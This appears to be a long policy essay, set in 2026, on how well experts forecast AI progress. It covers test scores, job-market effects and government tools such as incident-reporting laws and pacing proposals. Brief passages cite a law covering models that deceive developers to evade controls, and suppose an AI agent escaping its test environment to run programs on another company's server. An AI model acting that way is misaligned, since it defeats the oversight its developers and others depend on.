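The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which a foundation offers a million dollars. A 60% chance of such a result by 2040, spread at a constant rate, works out at less than one in ten by the end of 2026. The most sceptical quarter of the experts had given 30% or less for the whole period. The FrontierMath score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the panel's question may define saturation differently.

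According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached within weeks the score on a programming test that the median expert expected after five years. This result is uncertain because, as a reader pointed out in reply, the test had only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved one each, though not all the same one. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate is 33% could easily score 20% or 47%. The question also counts the best score by any model, so luck can raise the answer but not lower it.

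Checking such forecasts before their deadlines also biases the results. If something is forecast to happen by 2030, it can happen early and show that the forecast was too cautious, but the forecast cannot be shown to be too bold until 2030 is over. Early surprises will therefore be mostly underestimates, even if the experts are right on average. The 2022 questions about test scores had closed, so errors in either direction could have shown up, and the forecasts were still too low.

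Some LEAP questions have outcomes that no one can look up. The institute asked the experts which of three scenarios the world of 2030 would most resemble. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. No database will record which scenario came closest, so each expert predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030. The average for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected. A vote share is not a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the wording, but the 23% figure had already circulated as a probability.

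The panel has since revised its views upward. It rates AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. One revision is weak evidence, but surprises about AI capabilities have gone in the same direction since 2021, and forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now.

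### From under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, when the leading models scored under 1% and people could solve every game.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Under 1% | |
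| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the later ones from Faisal. The set-ups differ in what a model can remember during a long game, which takes many separate requests to the model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with these two features switched on. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the standard set-up.

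If a forecasting site had asked in March whether any model would score above 90% by December, the answer would be yes in the adapted set-up and, as of early December, no in the standard one. A forecaster who understood the technology perfectly could still have been judged wrong because of how the question was worded. ARC Prize now reports both figures, which is fair, since the standard set-up compares models under equal conditions and the adapted one is closer to how customers use them.

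Even the test's designers wrongly expected models that eventually solved a game to need many more moves than people. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

### What this does to trends and base rates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, gave a reason to hope that progress in AI would be predictable. Nobody can foresee a particular breakthrough, but progress in computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, and AI's performance in games and vision had shown similar trends. However, test scores often hide this regularity.

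A model's test score can stay near zero for years and then rise sharply even if its skill improves steadily. If a puzzle takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of the puzzles. At 90% a step it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. Scores on the first ARC test followed much the same pattern. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024. A forecast of no change would have been nearly right for four years and then missed by about 70 points.

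Statisticians can straighten such a curve by converting scores to log-odds, a scale the Good Judgment Project used to combine probabilities, but the resulting forecasts can still be wrong. The log-odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose by roughly 1.1 a month as the score went from about 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. Continuing that line to late November gives more than 95% in the standard set-up, but the best actual score was 81%. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, but by the time a third is available, scores may already be close to the maximum.

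A measure with no maximum score works better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software task that a model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the LEAP survey opened in April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, a doubling about every seven months. At that speed the record would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Yet the same panel's median date for eight hours was 2030, which would imply that progress slows to a quarter of that speed or less after December. The superforecasters said 2028. The medians come from two separate questions, and progress may slow, but the experts seem to have followed the trend in their December forecast and not in their longer-term one.

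Extrapolating from a trend has worked at least once for forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that language models have probably caught up with superforecasters within the period the institute had projected from the trend.

Base rates are harder to use for AI milestones than for political events. Forecasters can consult a record of past coups or resignations, but in 2022 no AI had ever won Olympiad gold. They could instead start from how long AI models took to beat earlier tests designed to defeat the models of the time, which suggests that a new test will be beaten within a few years. The winning entry in ARC Prize's contest on its second test scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026, and the organisation plans a fourth test for early 2027. Forecasting this way would have beaten most experts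 lately, but it relies on a handful of recent cases and could go out of date, as the Political Instability Task Force's model did.

### From a test score to a lost job

A model that passes a test affects employment only if employers adopt it and then need a different number of people. Suppose software can do 40% of the work in an occupation, a quarter of employers use it for that work, and it halves the time the work takes. It then saves 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%, of the occupation's hours. If the work becomes cheaper and customers buy 5% more of it, employment hardly changes. A new model that can do 80% of the work would surprise people who forecast test scores, but with the other figures unchanged it would save only 10% of the hours.

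*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. For example, two economists may both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect growth of 2% a year otherwise. If one expects growth of 3% in the rapid case and the other 8%, their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 3.8%. Better measurements of AI capability would not settle their disagreement about what rapid progress would do to growth.

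When asked to assume rapid progress, the experts in that study forecast growth of about 4% a year. They expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or some ten million jobs, to AI. Such changes would be large but have historical precedents.

Most forecasts of AI adoption cannot be scored yet. LEAP's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024, and self-driving cars to make 20% of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27%. The public expects 10% and 12%. The closest scored evidence, from the 2022 tournament, is mixed. Forecasters expected too little spending on AI and too much green hydrogen. Hydrogen needs new plants and software can simply be copied, which suggests that AI will spread faster than hydrogen did, though firms still have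 to reorganise their work around AI.

A model with a high score may also disappoint users. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reported that most feedback on the model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 was negative. Users found that it solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) described it as having "very low wisdom".

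The boldest forecasts about jobs came from the heads of AI companies. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That August, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, endorsed a post saying that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by past trends. Working in the AI industry doesn't seem to explain such differences. Only 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons between the panel's professional groups showed significant differences, not many more than chance would produce.

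### Four studies of the job market

By late 2026 researchers had begun to measure AI's effect on jobs, and they got different answers. Three of the four studies below use exposure, a rating of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do. Programmers and customer service staff rate high, and roofers rate low.

| Study (2026) | Place | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | United States | Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs with their peers | Employment 19% lower |
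| Banque de France | France | Exposed with other occupations since late 2022 | Permanent hiring of young people fell more, no discernible fall in total headcount |
| Statistics Canada | Canada | Hiring in more and less exposed jobs | Youth hiring fell in both, no broad evidence that AI had cut it substantially |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | United States | White-collar jobs with the pre-pandemic trend | 1.5 million fewer than expected |

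The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally replaces 100 leavers a year but hires only 80 people, its hiring falls by 20% and its headcount by just 2%, which normal fluctuations can easily hide. Most of the people it doesn't hire will be young, since the young make up a large share of new hires. The French results show this pattern. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen gave their paper a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement", even though they found a wide gap for the young.

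A 19% gap between the groups also does not mean that employment in the exposed group fell by 19%. If employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment among the peers rose from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19%. Some people who would once have become junior programmers may be working elsewhere.

The Canadian result is the best reason for caution about blaming AI. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and a weaker economy hurts new entrants to the job market first. If youth hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and 18% in other jobs, AI could explain the two-point difference but hardly the whole fall. Researchers who looked only at exposed jobs would attribute all 20 points to AI.

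The Burning Glass report is the most exposed to this problem, because it compares the present with a trend rather than with another group of workers. Its figure, which the news site Axios reported, includes the effects of everything that has changed since the pandemic. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms not hiring rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. But the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, and even in November 2024 generative AI was assisting with only about 4% of work hours, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline, though it may well have deepened it.

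Employers' expectations may also be reducing junior hiring. In LEAP's data, people with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new recruits at the 15 largest technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, but that share has since dropped to 7%. Managers who believe the forecasts of mass replacement may stop hiring juniors before the software can do their work, which would contribute to a drop in hiring that seems to confirm the forecasts.

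### Too cautious, or too early?

One can make a good case from this record that forecasters have been too cautious. Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI test scores in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and in hindsight their reasons for expecting a slowdown were poor. On this reading, the effects on jobs are only delayed. Hiring falls before headcount does, young workers are affected first, and a 19% gap is what the start of a large change would look like. The 2026 studies also cover a period before most firms could have used that autumn's models, so they are weak evidence about those models' effects.

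The argument on the other side is that any effect so far is small. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so Amodei's lower figure of 10% would mean some 17 million unemployed. Even if AI caused the entire white-collar gap of 1.5 million jobs, that would be less than 1% of the labour force. Nineteen months into a forecast that covers one to five years, none of the four studies shows unemployment on the scale he forecast. AI has made enormously surprising progress in mathematics and programming, but the accompanying changes in employment have so far been small and disputed.

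There is good evidence that forecasts of AI capability have been too cautious. On jobs, the evidence so far favours the sceptics, but Amodei's forecast runs until 2030. The difference in deadlines makes the sceptics look better now, and would make Amodei look better if unemployment jumped next year. The two possible causes of the fall in youth hiring should have different effects before 2030. If high interest rates and a weak economy caused most of the fall, the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs should narrow as the economy recovers, even as AI use rises. If AI caused it, the gap should widen as employers use AI for more hours of work, and should begin to appear among workers in their thirties and forties.

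## Government tools for anticipating and steering the effects of AI

Telling whether AI or a weak economy is holding back young workers requires regular data on which employers use AI and whom they hire. Acting Secretary of Labor Keith Sonderling admitted in August 2026 that the US government lacks this data, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026).

By the end of 2026 governments were trying to collect such figures, publishing scenarios and expert reports, and requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The heads of the largest AI companies were also proposing ways to slow the technology down, and each proposal depends on a forecast of what the slowdown would achieve. The older programmes suggest asking what each of these tools forecasts, whether anyone can score the forecast in time to use it, who has to act on it, and who could object to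 being studied or steered.

### Counting jobs

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House directed the Department of Labor to create an AI Workforce Research Hub to track AI's effect on jobs. In April 2026 Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, expected it to open within months, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). By late August the department had signed data-sharing agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. The department's web page for the project, *AI Workforce Hub*, lists 41 founding partners but describes the research as work still to be done.

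These partners hold records that government surveys lack. LinkedIn and Indeed have data on which jobs employers advertise, Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff, and OpenAI has data on how much people use its models. The surveys are also getting weaker because fewer firms and households answer them.

However, The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* points out that the companies with the most sensitive job cuts may be the least willing to share their figures. Suppose AI has led 100 of 1,000 firms to cut jobs, and 10 of those 100 join the hub, along with 360 of the other 900. The hub would find cuts at 10 of its 370 firms, or 2.7%, when the true figure is 10%. If this bias stayed constant, the trend would still be visible, but firms may become more secretive as job cuts become more controversial.

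The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced in the autumn of 2025 and which remains a bill, would make reporting compulsory. Companies would report the layoffs, new hires, retraining and unfilled positions that were substantially due to AI, and the department would publish the results every quarter. A second bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would write the hub into law and add questions about AI to federal surveys. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the second bill would require employers to disclose AI's role only in mass layoffs. That requirement would not cover a firm that stops recruiting graduates, and it could miss most of AI's effect on jobs, which may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*.

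GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six such bills and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. An employer may prefer to blame AI for layoffs when its sales have fallen, or may call replacing its call centre with software a reorganisation. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested linking surveys of firms' AI use to data on their hiring and wages. Employers would then not have to say what caused their layoffs, though firms that adopt AI may differ from others in other ways, such as growing faster.

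The hub mostly studies workers, but its 41 partners include no trade union, although Stockton called unions a "really important stakeholder". The companies have been far more willing to be studied than Chile was in 1965. Google, for example, has endorsed several of the workforce bills. The government may object to what the hub finds. In summer 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data. Sonderling shares the administration's doubts about mass job losses but has promised that the department will publish the hub's findings.

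Britain announced a similar body, the AI and the Future of Work Unit, in January 2026. Both are meant to measure what is happening now. If they published the same figures on fixed dates, forecasters could predict each release and learn within months how wrong their predictions were. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* contains one of the few direct proposals for better forecasts of which occupations AI will affect.

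A government can also prepare for job losses without predicting them. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a bill that would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the two senators who brought down the Policy Analysis Market in 2003, introduced it in October 2026. Nobody would have to forecast the jump or prove that AI caused it. But the extra help would arrive only after unemployment had risen, and it would miss many of the young people whom firms are not hiring, because American unemployment benefits generally go to people who have lost a job.

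### Scenarios and an expert report

The AI Action Plan also calls for the hub to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and another in which it disappoints. Outside government, the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, led by a former Commerce Secretary and a former Speaker of the House, is preparing plans for several possible futures.

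Scenarios are useful when experts disagree so widely, because an official can look for policies that would work in all of them. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that this uncertainty creates a risk that policymakers will be unprepared for disruption and that shortages of skilled people will slow the adoption of AI. But like *Global Trends*, scenarios can't be scored unless they include dates and probabilities.

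Suppose officials give a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%. They then estimate how likely AI is to assist with more than 15% of work hours by June 2027, and settle on 2% in the slow scenario, 20% in the moderate one and 70% in the rapid one. If the share does pass 15%, the probability of the rapid scenario rises to

(0.15 × 0.70) / (0.50 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 57%

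The officials would have a reason to change their plans three years before the scenarios end. An evaluator could also score their implicit forecast of 18.5% for work hours.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is broader. It summarises research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, and leaves policy to governments. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and its second edition came out in February 2026. That edition says that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at the current rate or speed up dramatically. This is a fair account of expert opinion, but no outcome could contradict it. An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The second edition appeared a month before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and so before the models' rapid gains on that test.

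### What incident reports leave out

Two state laws could in time provide something like event data for AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's definition covers four kinds of incident:

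- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

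| | Event data from the news | Incident reports under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Journalists | The company that built the model |
| What counts | Any listed action, from a threat to an attack | Four kinds of serious incident |
| Delay | 10 to 15 minutes after a story arrived, in ICEWS | Up to 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Who can read it | Researchers, after the release of the ICEWS data | State officials, with an anonymised public summary each year from 2027 |

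If an AI agent escaped its test environment and ran programs on another company's server for a week, without hurting anyone or concealing anything, the California law as worded would probably not require the developer to report it. Yet a forecaster would most want to count minor escapes like this. JASON advised the Pentagon to study frequent small events to learn about rare large ones, and the law's definition of a reportable incident leaves out nearly all the small ones.

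A count of only the most serious incidents will contain too few cases to learn from. Even if such incidents averaged three a year, about one year in twenty would have none, so a year with no reports would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

When reports arrive, analysts will have to adjust for how much people use AI. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third. They will also have to avoid counting an incident twice when a developer reports it to both states, just as the ICEWS software had to avoid counting one clash many times when many newspapers covered it. As long as individual reports are confidential, a forecasting site cannot settle a question such as "Will California receive a report by 30 June?"

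Other sources of data may follow. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports a US Senate proposal for disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. The White House has also taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. The hotline might give early warning, but it would be a private channel between two governments and would not provide data for researchers.

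### How much time a wait would buy

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They acknowledged that it is hard to predict how much this automation would speed up progress. Any estimate of what a slowdown would achieve depends on that prediction.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help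 develop the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

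A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of W days, the company then falls behind by

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

A 60-day wait sets the company back 10 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and 30 days if it doubles the speed. The delay recurs with each new model, so the total can exceed 60 days. The wait has little effect when models improve gradually and much more when each one is a big leap, which is when Amodei most wants a brake.

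Nobody can check the figure of 126 days, because nobody will see what would have happened without the wait. But a company could measure s. When a wait ends, it could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams, give it to the other half a month later, and compare how much the two groups get done during that month. A 60-day wait would set research back by only five or six days if the model made teams 10% faster, but by 40 days if it made them three times as fast.

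Anthropic's six-week training delay seems to gain even less time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The delay happens once, at one company, and smaller experiments continue in the meantime. Both estimates come from the same group's model, which has no record of forecasting superintelligence because there has never been one. They are good evidence that a short pause does not postpone dangerous capabilities by the same length of time, but poor evidence for any exact number of days.

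Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than America's lead over China will last, so he wants a pause and an international agreement. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

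Critics also object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to cost the company much.

### Limits measured by perplexity

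On the day Amodei published the second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and N is the number of words, then

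perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Suppose a model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5% in turn. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing each time between four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

A limit on perplexity relies on the assumption that models that predict text better also have more dangerous abilities. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disputed this four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much better at programming without making it better at predicting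 ordinary text.

A company could game the perplexity measure simply by blurring the probabilities its model reports. If the model gives the right word a 50% probability but reports 40%, its perplexity rises from 2 to 2.5 and it looks weaker, although it can do the same work. Inspectors with access to the model could catch this. As Goodhart's law suggests, though, they could do little about a company that obeyed the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning.

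A big advantage of the proposal over a waiting period is that forecasters can test its central assumption within weeks. Each time a company finishes a model, forecasters could use the model's perplexity to predict its score on a test of hacking skill, then run the test. If the predictions were repeatedly wrong, the companies would learn that perplexity was the wrong measure before they had relied on it for long.

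### The four questions, tool by tool

| Tool | What it forecasts | Can anyone score it in time? | Who must act | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hub and British unit | Nothing yet, but they measure jobs and AI use | Yes, if they publish on fixed dates | Labour and education ministries | Workers, firms with secrets, ministers who dislike the findings |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Nothing, but it asks employers what AI caused | The numbers yes, the causes no | Congress, then employers | Employers |
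| Longer benefits after a jump in unemployment | Nothing | No need | Congress, once | Whoever pays for the benefits |
| Official scenarios | Several possible futures | Only with dates and probabilities | Departments that make long-term plans | Officials whose policies fail in some scenarios |
| International AI Safety Report | A range of paths to 2030 | No, the range covers every outcome | National governments | Governments and companies that reject its account of the risks |
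| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing, but they could supply a base rate | Not while reports are confidential | Developers and state officials | Developers |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | That the wait buys enough time for safety work | The speed-up from a new model yes, the time gained no | Congress, then every leading developer | Rival companies, and critics who want a full pause |
| Limits on perplexity | That better text prediction means more danger | Yes, with each new model | The leading companies together | Companies outside the agreement |

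### How AI differs from coups and civil wars

Some of the people who ran the older programmes later worked on AI. Jason Matheny managed ACE at IARPA and in 2022 became head of RAND, which took over the INFER forecasting platform. Adam Russell ran Ground Truth, Next Generation Social Science and SCORE at DARPA, and in 2024 joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. Their careers show that governments had people who knew how to score forecasts, but ACE had such people too, and few intelligence reports used its methods.

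The effects of AI may well be easier to anticipate than coups and civil wars were. ICEWS had to infer what governments and rebels were doing from news stories, whereas AI companies have a record of almost everything people do with their models. If accountants began to hand most of their tax work to AI, the companies could see it within days, long before it showed up in an official survey. The data would be particularly good for forecasting gradual changes in habit.

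The hub's weak point is access to data, because it depends on what companies volunteer. Anthropic, whose chief executive made one of the boldest forecasts about jobs, is not among its founding partners. Usage records also show only what people do with AI, so finding out whom employers decide against hiring requires linking those records to payrolls.

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they are publicly known, whereas a government trying to prevent a coup may not know who is plotting it. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. It also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governments rarely had such direct influence over the events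 that ICEWS tried to forecast.

This makes it much easier to steer how companies develop AI, but not how AI affects jobs, because millions of employers decide whether to use it. American rules also cannot bind Chinese developers, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Language models have also made forecasting far cheaper than it was in ACE. A small unit could use them to forecast every figure the hub publishes, for every occupation, and track its own errors. But the intelligence agencies' prediction market failed because it lacked an owner and readers, and better forecasts would not have saved it. The companies that governments want to monitor also build the strongest forecasting systems. A government that used one company's model for advice on whether to restrict that company would be wise to use a rival's model too, and to track the accuracy of both.

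AI is also harder to forecast because it changes so fast. Even the Political Instability Task Force's model, built on slow-changing conditions, went out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Department of Labor took 13 months to go from the Action Plan to its agreements with the big technology companies. In about the same time, AI models passed levels that LEAP's experts had not expected them to reach for years.
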